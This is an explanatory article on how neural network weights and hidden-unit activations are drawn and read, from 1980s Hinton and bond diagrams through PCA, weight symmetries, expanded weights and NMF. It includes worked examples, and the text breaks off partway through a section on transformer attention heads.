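# Visualising the weights and hidden units of neural networks, and how they change over training

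## What there is to draw: weights, activations and two kinds of time

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little until the program's outputs are close to the ones its builders want. The finished network may sort photographs or continue a text, but a reader can learn almost nothing about how it does so from a printout of its numbers. Since the 1980s researchers have therefore drawn the numbers as grids of black and white squares, small images, curves, scatter plots and, recently, maps of a language model's parts at successive stages of training.

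Most of these pictures show either weights or activations. *Weights* are the strengths of the connections inside the network. They change during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. *Activations* are the outputs of the network's units for a particular input, so they change with every input. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, also lists the wiring diagram and summary figures such as the error rate. All of these pictures are limited because a network's behaviour depends on many units acting together, which is hard to show in two dimensions.

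### A network small enough to write down

The computing element of a network is the *unit*. It adds up weighted inputs and outputs one number. In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, with the bias written separately, unit $j$ computes

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i + b_j, \qquad y_j = f(x_j).$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of a unit $i$ that feeds into unit $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on that connection, and $b_j$ is the *bias*, equivalent to a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The function $f$ is nonlinear. The 1986 paper used an S-shaped curve, $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

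Units sit in layers. Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and *hidden units* lie between them. The task determines what the outputs should be but not what a hidden unit should represent, which is the main reason to visualise hidden units.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output that simply adds up what it receives. Its task is "exclusive or": output 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One solution has

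$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2.$$

The four weights into the hidden units are 1, −1, −1 and 1, the two weights out of them are both 1, and all three biases are 0.

| Input | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training finds such weights by repeatedly correcting them. Rumelhart and colleagues measured the total error as half the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs, $E=\tfrac12\sum(y-d)^2$, and changed every weight by a small step that lowers the error, $\Delta w=-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$. Suppose the weight from hidden unit 1 to the output is 0.6 and everything else is already right. Input (1, 0) then gives 0.6 instead of 1. The derivative for that weight is (0.6 − 1) × 1 = −0.4,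 and the other three inputs add nothing to it because hidden unit 1 outputs 0 for all of them. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight rises to 0.64. The same sweep through the inputs also adjusts the other weights and biases that contributed to the error, and training then repeats the sweep. One of the 1986 networks, which detected whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, needed 1,425 sweeps through its 64 possible inputs.

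Training starts from small random weights. Two hidden units in the same layer that began with identical weights would receive identical corrections and stay identical.

### The numbers as arrays

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. The checkpoints from a run form a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per weight. Each row is also a point in *weight space*, which has one axis per weight, and training traces a path through that space. The weight space of the small network above has nine dimensions, counting biases as weights.

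Activations need a bigger array. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) arranges them along three axes: the stage of training, the hidden unit and the input. One of its networks had three layers of 64 hidden units and trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. Recording every hidden unit's activation for 1,000 inputs after each epoch would give 192 × 300 × 1,000 numbers, or 57.6 million, even though most people in the field would consider the network very small.

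At any one checkpoint, the array reduces to a table of inputs against units like the one above. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to read such a table. The numbers for one input across all units of a layer form an *activation vector*, a point in a space with one axis per unit. The numbers for one unit across all inputs form that unit's profile. A scatter plot of the vectors has a dot for each input, and a scatter plot of the profiles has a dot for each unit. The two plots look alike, so readers need to know what the dots represent before interpreting their positions.

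Profiles also make it possible to compare units in different layers. These units usually have different numbers of incoming weights, so their weights do not fit into one space, but recording their responses to the same 1,000 inputs gives each unit 1,000 values. This is one reason why Gigante and colleagues worked from activations.

### Two clocks

A *recurrent* network takes its input one piece at a time, such as a sentence word by word, and feeds its hidden activations back into itself at every step, so that they carry a trace of what came before. Its activations therefore change over both *training time*, measured in updates to the weights, and *sequence time*, measured in steps through one input.

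*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) describes the hidden activations and weights of a recurrent network as two kinds of memory. The hidden activations change at every step and hold the history of the current sequence. The weights typically change only at the end of a sequence and hold what the network has learned in general. There are also far more weights than hidden activations. A network with $H$ hidden units, $I$ inputs and $O$ outputs has $H$ hidden activations and $H^2+IH+HO$ weights, so one with 100 hidden units, 50 inputs and 10 outputs has 100 hidden activations and 16,000 weights.

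A moving dot can show either a network changing as it learns or a trained network processing a sentence, during which its weights stay fixed. Axis labels such as "step" or "time" could refer to either. A full record of a recurrent network needs to track both training time and position in the sequence, so the activation array gains a fourth axis for sequence position.

Rumelhart and colleagues drew sequence time as space by unrolling a recurrent network into a layered one, with one layer for each time step and the same weights between each pair of consecutive layers. Weights usually change only over training time, but Ba and colleagues gave their network an additional matrix of "fast weights" that decay slightly at every time step and are updated with the latest hidden activations. A picture of those weights would have to show how they change over sequence time.

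### How much there is

The best-known weight picture from the 1986 paper shows the connections from 24 input units, one for each person in two family trees, to six hidden units. These 144 weights fit easily in a corner of a page.

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has about 25 million parameters (weights and biases together), according to *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018). A 3840 by 2160 screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so drawing a single checkpoint at one pixel per parameter would fill about three screens.

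Current language models are much larger than this. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one pixel each, they would fill about 338,000 screens, and viewing one screen per second would take almost four days without a break. Storage is also a problem. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* (2026) reports that a copy of Amazon's Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, takes up 2.22 terabytes in a format that uses two bytes per number. A hundred checkpoints at that precision would take up 222 terabytes.

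A single token (a word or a piece of one) produces fewer activations than the model has weights, but the total grows with every token. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so one activation vector per layer comes to 666,624 numbers per token. A dozen tokens fill the screen, and the model accepts up to a million.

Nobody looks at all of this. People select a few units, average over many, or compress.

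### Different numbers, same function

Swap the two hidden units of the little network, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. The list of six weights changes from (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1), while the output for every possible input stays the same. This holds for any hidden layer. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, who credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990, write it with a permutation matrix $P$, a table of zeros and ones that reorders a list:

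$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}.$$

The rows of one layer's weights move, and the columns of the next layer's weights move with them.

A layer of 12 units can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways. For a version of ResNet-50, Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{55109}$ equivalent arrangements, compared with about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Only the random seed determines which arrangement a training run ends in.

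The order of hidden units in a picture carries no information. Neighbouring squares in a grid of units may be unrelated, unlike the pixels of an input image, whose order comes from the data. Within a single run, a unit keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next, so an animation of that run makes sense. Comparing two runs side by side needs more care, because unit 7 in one run does not correspond to unit 7 in another.

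The two versions of the little network compute the same thing but are a distance of 4 apart in weight space. Halfway between them, all four incoming weights are zero, and the network outputs 0 whatever the input. So distance in weight space is a poor guide to difference in behaviour. Ainsworth and colleagues partly addressed this problem by reordering one network's units to match another's, pairing units with similar activations or similar weights. After matching two separately trained ResNet image classifiers, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other without the error rising. They also constructed a pair of networks for which no reordering achieves this, though that pair did not come from ordinary training.

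ReLU units allow another change. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so for any positive number $\alpha$

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)=\frac{a}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,w\cdot x+\alpha\,b),$$

where $w$ stands for a unit's incoming weights, $b$ for its bias and $a$ for an outgoing weight. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the same rule for every hidden unit of a deep network, each with its own $\alpha$. In the little network, hidden unit 1 could have incoming weights of 10 and −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. A drawing that scales each square to its weight would show two huge squares going in and a speck coming out, and the network would behave exactly as before. The drawn size of a weight is therefore not its importance.

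Activations have the same problem, since hidden unit 1 now outputs 10 where it used to output 1. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that if units are ranked by how much their activations vary, rescaling can put them in any order, provided each one varies at all. The same proof shows that rescaling does not change the variance of a unit's activation multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights, which makes this product a safer measure. Gigante and colleagues instead *z-scored* each unit at each epoch, subtracting its mean over the inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary scale, but it also makes a unit that barely responds to the inputs look as responsive as its neighbours.

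Trained networks probably use less of this freedom than the algebra permits. Many training recipes penalise the sum of squared weights, which favours a balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. That sum is 6 for the original little network and 203.01 for the lopsided one. Theiss and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function determines the geometry of the activations. Without such a constraint, they found networks with spare units that computed exactly the same function, even though the similarities among activation vectors in one network were nearly uncorrelated with those in another. The rescaling rule does not apply to S-shaped units like those of 1986, though the reordering rule still does.

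### Flattening many dimensions with PCA

A *projection* is any rule that gives each high-dimensional point a position in two or three dimensions. The oldest in common use is *principal component analysis*, or PCA, which works on both checkpoints and activation vectors. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. The plot uses the first two or three directions as its axes.

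Put the points in a table $X$ with $n$ rows, one per point, and $d$ columns, one per axis. Subtract each column's mean to get $\hat X$. The directions are the vectors $v_k$ of length 1 that satisfy

$$\hat X^{\top}\hat X\,v_k=\lambda_k v_k,$$

numbered from the largest $\lambda_k$ down. The positions of the points along direction $k$ are $\hat X v_k$, and the share of the total variance that this direction captures is $\lambda_k/\sum_j\lambda_j$.

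The four activation vectors of the little network are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their mean is (0.25, 0.25), and subtracting it gives

$$\hat X^{\top}\hat X=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.25\\-0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ with $\lambda_1=1$, and the second is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ with $\lambda_2=0.5$. A plot of the first direction alone keeps two thirds of the variance. It places input (1, 0) at 0.71, input (0, 1) at −0.71, and both other inputs at 0.

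The picture separates the inputs sensibly, but the network's output, $h_1+h_2$, depends only on the *second* direction. PCA ranks directions by how widely the activations spread along them, and the directions with the most spread need not be the ones later layers use.

Rescaling distorts the picture more. Multiplying hidden unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, as before, changes the activation vectors to (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first direction now accounts for 99% of the variance and points almost exactly along hidden unit 1. Input (1, 0) lands at 7.50 and the other three land between −2.52 and −2.49, so input (0, 1), which should give 1, is almost indistinguishable from the two inputs that should give 0. The picture is worse even though the first direction's share of the variance has risen and the network computes the same function. Z-scoring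 both units before finding the directions restores the original arrangement. Reordering the units does no harm here, because it leaves all distances between activation vectors unchanged.

For a large network, $\hat X^{\top}\hat X$ is too big to work with directly. With ResNet-50 it would have 25 million rows and as many columns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use the standard alternative, $\hat X\hat X^{\top}$, which has one row and one column per checkpoint, so a hundred checkpoints need only a 100 by 100 table. It has the same non-zero $\lambda_k$, and the directions follow from it by one multiplication. PCA is also linear, so a straight line in the full space stays straight on the page or collapses to a point. This is not true of *neighbour embeddings*, such as t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep near points near but don't preserve large distances.

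## Drawing the weights of a small network

A network with a few dozen weights is small enough to draw each weight as a separate mark, without PCA. The only decisions are where to put the marks and how to turn a number into a shape. Two designs from the 1980s differ in these choices. One arranges the weights in a grid, and the other attaches them to the network's wiring diagram.

### Squares and triangles

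A *Hinton diagram*, named after Geoffrey Hinton, shows each weight as a square. White means a positive weight, which pushes the receiving unit's output up, and black means a negative one, which pushes it down. The area of the square gives the size of the weight, so the side for a weight $w$ is

$$s=k\sqrt{|w|},$$

where $k$ is the same for the whole picture. All the weights into one unit sit together in a row or a block. Using area fits a wide range of weights into a small grid: in cells 20 pixels wide, the squares can have areas from 1 pixel to 400, so the largest weight on show can be 400 times the smallest.

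By 1995, users of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator (SNNS) could watch the weights develop during training in a live Hinton diagram. Its *Weight Display* has the sending units along the top and the receiving units down the sides. Filled squares represent positive weights and empty frames negative ones, and clicking any square shows its exact value. On colour screens all the squares are the same size, and their colours run from bright red for large negative weights through white for zero to bright green for large positive ones.

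Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization* (1989), objected that a grid like this relates only indirectly to the structure of the network. Their alternative, the *bond diagram*, shows the connections between units. Each unit is a circle, with triangles extending from it towards the units it feeds. The length of a triangle gives the size of the weight or, if the user prefers, how fast the weight is changing. Red triangles are positive and blue ones negative, whereas in SNNS red means negative. The area of a circle gives the unit's threshold, which is its bias with the sign reversed.

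### Reading the symmetry network

The 1986 symmetry detector suits both kinds of picture because Rumelhart and colleagues printed all of its connection weights. It has six on/off inputs, two hidden units with an S-shaped output curve, and one output unit that should turn on when the inputs read the same in both directions. The last two columns of the table give the size of each mark relative to the mark for a weight of 3.6.

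| Input unit | Weight to hidden unit 1 | Weight to hidden unit 2 | Side of square | Length of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | −14.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | −3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | −7.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −7.2 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | −14.2 | 14.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

In a Hinton diagram, the weights into hidden unit 1 appear as a row of six squares: large white, small black, medium white, medium black, small white, large black. If the row were folded down the middle, every square would land on one of the same size and the opposite colour. So when the input is symmetrical, the two halves cancel and the hidden unit receives 0 from the inputs. The same holds for hidden unit 2. The hidden units' negative biases then keep them off, and the output unit's bias of 6.4 turns it on.

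The three sizes matter too. If all six weights had the same size, the row 1 1 0 0 0 0 would also give hidden unit 1 a total of 0, because the first two weights have opposite signs, and the network would classify that row as symmetrical. With sizes in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the eight possible patterns in the left half produce eight different totals (−3.6, 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.6, 14.2, 17.8 and 21.4), and only the mirror-image pattern in the right half cancels each one. The asymmetrical rows that bring hidden unit 1 closest to 0 are 1 1 0 1 0 0 and its reverse, which give totals of 3.4 and −3.4 in one order or the other.

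The second row of squares repeats the first with the colours swapped, so an asymmetrical input that pushes one hidden unit down pushes the other up. A single hidden unit would miss half of these inputs. Whichever unit turns on has a weight of −8.8 to the output, which more than cancels the output's bias of 6.4. With one hidden unit fully on and the other fully off, the output is $f(6.4-8.8)=f(-2.4)\approx0.08$.

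A bond diagram contains the same solution. Each input has two triangles of almost equal length and opposite colour, one pointing to each hidden unit, and the triangles of inputs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 match in length. Wejchert and Tesauro trained a network of the same shape and saw a hierarchy in its triangles, with the largest weights on the outermost pair of inputs and smaller ones on the other pairs. Which pair gets which size depends on the random starting weights. In an animated version they saw the signs of the weights into the hidden units settle early in training and the relative sizes later. (They gave the path of the weights a separate picture, the trajectory diagram.)

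The 1 : 2 : 4 ratio is easy to see in the lengths but harder to see in the squares, because a reader who compares the sides of the squares will take 14.2 to be about twice 3.6 when it is about four times as large.

### A family tree in black and white

The family-tree picture of 1986 is a Hinton diagram. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) discusses it at greater length than Rumelhart and colleagues do. The network learned two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have exactly the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Given a person and one of twelve relationships, the network had to output the relative. For "Colin" and "has aunt" it should turn on two output units, because Colin has two aunts. The trees yield 104 such facts, and Hinton trained the network on 100 of them.

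Only one of the 24 person units is on at a time, so nothing in the input indicates that Colin is English, young or related to anyone. In the diagram, each of the six hidden units has a block with two rows of twelve squares. The English people are in the top row, and each person's Italian counterpart is directly below.

Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so a hidden unit's activation for that person is $f(w+b)$, where $w$ is the weight from that input unit and $b$ is the hidden unit's bias. Each square therefore shows fairly directly how the hidden unit responds to one person. In the symmetry network, several inputs can be on together and a hidden unit's activation depends on their combined effect, so a single square does not show the unit's response in the same way.

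In the block for unit 1, the top and bottom rows differ, and the unit mainly separates English people from Italian people. In most of the other blocks, the bottom row roughly repeats the top one, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produce similar activations. This lets the network apply what it learned from one tree to the other. Unit 2 sorts people by generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 separates the branches of the family. Neither account interprets units 3, 4 and 5.

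Hinton was surprised that none of the six units encodes a person's sex. He explained that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person adds no information. A second Hinton diagram, which shows the weights from the twelve relationship units, supports this, because one of the six units they feed into encodes only the sex of the answer. He expected that including relationships such as "spouse" would have changed the result.

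Seeing these patterns depends heavily on how the squares are arranged. Shuffling the order of the 24 people would not change the network, but it would make most of the patterns look random. Nationality stands out because Hinton gave each nationality its own row, and a reader without the family trees would probably not have found the generations.

The network's behaviour also provides some evidence. Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out, then repeated the whole procedure from different random weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Four cases is a small test, but in every case the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree. One would expect this mistake if the two trees share hidden units in the way the squares suggest.

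The sizes of the squares are easier to interpret than usual because of *weight decay*. After every update, Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2%. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error halves in about 346 updates, and after the full 1,500 it has 5% of its starting size, which makes its square tiny. A useful weight stops shrinking when the correction from training balances the decay. For plain steps of size $\varepsilon$, this happens when

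$$\varepsilon\left|\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}\right|\approx0.002\,|w|.$$

Hinton also added part of each weight change to the next one, which only multiplies the left-hand side by a constant. So the final size of a weight is proportional to how quickly the error would rise if the weight shrank a little more.

Weight decay made the weights easier to read, but the network was trained for longer. Without decay, it reached negligible error after 573 sweeps through the training facts, while the weights in the picture come from 1,500 sweeps with decay. Decay also sometimes caused two units to develop nearly identical weights, each half the size that one unit doing the job alone would need, because $(0.5w)^2+(0.5w)^2$ is less than $w^2$. Such a pair would look like two weak units in a Hinton diagram.

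### What the drawings leave out

For *NVIS* (2000), a bachelor's project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Streeter built an interactive tool for drawing networks. The project's chapter *Preliminary Research* reviews existing visualisations, drawing on Craven and Shavlik's survey *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1992). Its main criticism of the Hinton diagram is that it doesn't show the network's topology, or wiring. A reader can see what feeds each unit but has trouble seeing how the units work together. Even in the symmetry network, a reader following input 1 to the output has to find its square in two different rows and then look up the hidden units' outgoing weights elsewhere.

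The bond diagram solves that problem, but like the Hinton diagram it doesn't show activations. To find which hidden unit comes on for the row 1 1 0 1 0 0, the reader has to add up the weights, as above, which is too tedious in a larger network.

*Preliminary Research* notes that people make more errors when they judge areas than when they judge lengths or angles. The bond diagram shows weights by the lengths of triangles, but long triangles use up screen space. It shows thresholds by the areas of discs, which makes them hard to compare with the weights. For their simplest example, Wejchert and Tesauro trained a network without hidden units to output 1 when more than half of its inputs are on. Its bond diagram has positive triangles of roughly equal length and one large disc. With five inputs of weight $w$ each, the threshold must lie between $2w$ and $3w$. Checking that means comparing the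 area of a disc with the length of a triangle, which people cannot do by eye.

As with the rescaled ReLU unit, a small weight out of a hidden unit can cancel a large one into it. For this reason Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, base the width of each line on the product of the two weights when they draw the network's response to a single input. For whole data sets they adapt an older formula, which starts from the share of hidden unit $j$'s influence on output $o$ that comes from input $i$:

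$$r_{ijo}=\frac{|w_{ij}w_{jo}|}{\sum_k|w_{kj}w_{jo}|}.$$

They then add up these shares over the hidden units. The outgoing weight $w_{jo}$ is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as any other. The formula is also misleading for the symmetry network, where it gives inputs 1 and 6 about 28% of the importance each, inputs 3 and 4 about 14%, and inputs 2 and 5 about 7%. The task depends on all six equally, because flipping any one input of a symmetrical row makes it asymmetrical. The weights differ in size so that different patterns in half of the row give different totals.

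Tzeng and Ma had more success with activations. They drew each hidden unit at a size based on its share of the total activation for the average input, and removed four small ones from a network that classified boundaries in a head scan. Running the network then took 15% less computation, and the result changed by only about 0.5%.

Of several late-1990s programs meant to fill these gaps, *Preliminary Research* rates EasyNN highest. It drew weights as lines of varying thickness, green for positive and red for negative, and put small bar charts inside the hidden and output units to show their input, activation, bias and error. The bars need a minimum size, so this only works with few units. Craven and Shavlik instead built networks whose wiring and starting weights came from a set of roughly correct rules, which makes the weights easier to interpret because a reader can relate them to the rules.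 In an ordinary network only the inputs and outputs have names, which is a big part of why the first layer of the family-tree network is much easier to read than the middle layers would be.

### Too many lines

In 1989, computer speed partly limited the size of the networks that could be drawn in real time. Wejchert and Tesauro's workstation could handle up to about 30 weights, and they needed a faster machine for anything larger. The symmetry network, with 14 weights and three biases, is within that limit, but the family-tree network is well over it, with 576 weights not counting biases. Wejchert and Tesauro left networks with thousands of units and tens of thousands of weights to future work.

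Faster machines removed that limit, but the drawings were still cluttered. Streeter's prototype placed the units of a fully connected network around a circle and joined them with lines, which were brighter for larger weights. A white disc inside each unit showed its activation. *Preliminary Research* includes drawings with 15, 30 and 60 units to illustrate the problem of scale. These networks have 105, 435 and 1,770 pairs of units to join, and each pair can have a connection in both directions. Four times as many units therefore means about 17 times as many lines.

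The finished tool added a grid view, the *Compact matrix representation*, which shows each layer of weights as a table of coloured cells, with a column for each sending unit and a row for each receiving one, so that many networks fit on the screen at once. As in a Hinton diagram, the marks never cross, but paths from one layer to the next are hard to follow, so users still needed the wiring diagram beside the grid. *NVIS* (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, 2001), the published paper on the tool, shows both views for a network that works out the parity of a four-bit number. Tzeng and Ma accept that NVIS could display larger networks but say that with many weights the picture becomes too complex to understand. They also call Hinton and bond diagrams impractical for large networks.

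*Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020) gives a rough measure of how quickly this happens. Participants looked at drawings of general networks (points joined by lines, with no connection to machine learning) and tried to find the shortest path between two points. They failed on more than half of the trials when the network had 50 or more points and six lines per point. The family-tree network from 1986, though tiny by today's standards, is already in that range, with 90 units and about 6.4 weights per unit. The comparison is loose, because a neural network's layers make its drawing more orderly than the ones in the experiment, and because its reader wants to know more than the shortest path.

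### Live diagrams today

Wiring diagrams are now used mainly in teaching, where teachers want small networks. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a recent example, a browser tool. The user picks a data set, such as measurements of iris flowers with four features and three species, adds layers and units, and presses play. Each connection is labelled with its weight, and its thickness can show the weight's size. Green pulses travel from the inputs to the outputs while each unit displays its activation. Red pulses then carry the error back, and each weight changes when the error reaches its unit, so the user can see the values before and after an update. The staggered timing makes the updates easier to follow, but the standard procedure calculates all the corrections from the old weights before changing any of them. Hovering over a unit shows its weighted sum.

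NeuroViz shows the wiring, the weights and the activations on one screen, which neither of the 1980s designs did. To find out whether this helps, Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students in computer science and data science, all of whom had already studied neural networks, to compare it with six other tools. Each student spent five to seven minutes with each tool, in random order and without set tasks, and filled in a questionnaire after the last one.

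NeuroViz had the highest average usability score, 81 out of 100. TensorFlow Playground, an older browser tool that also trains small networks live, scored 78, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the other tools have different purposes. Netron, which came last with 60, only displays a network's architecture. Sharma and Rawassizadeh report a significant advantage in usability over four of the six tools and no significant differences in mental workload. Their test seems too strict, because they multiplied each p-value by six to allow for six comparisons and also divided the significance threshold by six, when either step would do. With a single correction, NeuroViz does significantly better than every tool except TensorFlow Playground on both usability and mental workload.

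The abstract also claims that over 70% of participants finished with a substantially stronger sense that training is transparent. The figure is based on 19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, and those 19 are 61% of all 31 students. The question was about the tools in general rather than NeuroViz.

These findings are all the students' opinions. The questionnaire covered usability, effort, trust and preference, and the closest it came to measuring performance was asking how much the students felt they had accomplished. The study did not test whether they read the diagrams correctly, for example by asking which input had the most influence on a unit or which weights would grow at the next update. Sharma and Rawassizadeh list a longer study of learning outcomes as future work.

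## Drawing the weights of a deep network

As in the family-tree network, the first layer of weights in a deep network is the easiest to read, because it connects hidden units directly to the input.

### Filters in the first layer

In a *convolutional* network, a common design for images, each unit takes its input from a small window, and copies of the unit with the same weights cover every position in the image. If a first-layer unit's window is 7 pixels square, the unit has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. These weights can be drawn as a small colour image in which zero is mid-grey, positive weights brighten their colour and negative weights darken it. The picture, often called a *filter*, resembles the patch of image that excites the unit most, because among patches of equal contrast, the one that matches the weights gives the largest weighted sum.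 Many first-layer filters are stripes at some angle or blobs of colour.

A unit in a later layer also has a window, but at each position it may receive input from 200 units instead of three colours, so its weights can't be shown as one full-colour picture. To interpret a large weight from unit 57, a reader also needs to know what unit 57 responds to.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) collects ways around these problems, with examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. It belongs to a series that began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which claims that the connections between units contain meaningful algorithms.

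### Labelling both ends of a weight

The weights between one sending unit and one receiving unit form a small grid, with one number for each position in the window, which is easy to draw as a heat map. To give the grid meaning, Voss and colleagues label it with a picture for each of the two units, usually a *feature visualisation*, an image optimised to make the unit respond strongly. They compare these pictures to variable names in a computer program. A row of such grids shows the strongest inputs to one unit, and a table of them shows how two families of units connect, such as the curve detectors in neighbouring layers.

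Voss and colleagues took all the weights of a car-detecting unit at one position in its input window, treated them as a direction in the activation space of the layer below, and generated an image for that direction. They repeated this for every position and got a grid of images with car windows in the upper part and wheels underneath.

The accuracy of these labels depends on the pictures. Many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and one image per unit or position may show only one of them.

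### Multiplying weights to skip a layer

Weights between neighbouring layers can hide a simple relationship between layers further apart. Take two input units, two hidden units and two output units. In the matrices below, each row belongs to a receiving unit and each column to a sending one:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

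Every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, but the product shows that output 1 depends only on input 2, and output 2 only on input 1. Voss and colleagues call the entries of such a product *expanded weights*.

The product is exact only if the hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged. Suppose they are ReLU units. Input (2, 1) gives hidden sums of 5 and 1, both positive, and the outputs are 3 and 6, as the product predicts. Input (1, 2) gives hidden sums of 4 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the outputs are 4 and 4, while the product predicts 6 and 3. Whenever hidden unit 2 is off and hidden unit 1 is on, the weights that really connect inputs to outputs are

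$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each combination of hidden units that are on and off has its own product, and expanded weights show only one of them.

The exclusive-or network is close to the worst case for expanded weights. Its expanded weights are 1 − 1 = 0 for one input and −1 + 1 = 0 for the other, although the output depends on both. Voss and colleagues found the same problem in InceptionV1. Unit 345 of layer mixed3b responds to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Detectors of fine texture two layers back excite it through some intermediate units and inhibit it through others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the detectors seem to have no influence.

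In other cases the product is useful. Unit 208 of the same layer responds to patches with a black and white centre. Its five strongest inputs from the layer below all distinguish black and white from colour, and it is hard to tell from their weights alone what they detect together. Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through to the layer before that and drew the 18 largest expanded weights. These show that the unit responds to the absence of colour in the middle of its window.

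They also multiply the weights across *bottleneck* layers, where InceptionV1 reduces many units to a few to save computation. The units there are often polysemantic and hard to label, so it helps to connect the wider layers on either side directly.

### Reducing the weights to a few patterns

A unit with a 5 by 5 window and 32 input units has 800 weights, which form a table $W$ of 25 positions by 32 input units. *Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, approximates a table by a few patterns that can be added together but not subtracted. With three patterns,

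$$W_{pi}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{3}S_{pk}F_{ki},$$

where $F_{ki}$ is the share of input unit $i$ in pattern $k$ and $S_{pk}$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at position $p$. Drawing the three strengths at each position as red, green and blue turns the unit into a small colour image again. Voss and colleagues recommend a version of this as a quick first look. It doesn't reveal what the unit responds to, but it shows whether the weights have any spatial structure, and it shows dozens of units at a glance. In the last few layers of networks that average over all positions at the end, it revealed that the weights form horizontal bands.

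Labelling the patterns makes them more informative. Six units in InceptionV1 respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, each at a different angle. NMF reduced the weights of these units to two patterns, one of fine-texture detectors and one of coarse-texture detectors. Each unit combines the two patterns in a different spatial arrangement.

This has its own drawbacks. A pattern can be polysemantic, like a unit. For the boundary detector above, one pattern would contain the detectors for both directions. Each unit or group of units also gets its own patterns, so pictures of different parts of the network don't fit together unless the reader converts the patterns back into units.

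All these methods concentrate on large weights and leave out a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues admit they don't know how much of the network's behaviour depends on the small weights.

### Which products to draw in a transformer

Most language models use the *transformer* design. Each token has an activation vector called the *residual stream*, and every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Some layers consist of ordinary hidden units, and others of *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

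An attention head has four weight matrices: query, key, value and output. Suppose $x_t$ is the vector of the current token and $x_s$ that of an earlier one. The head calculates a score for the pair,

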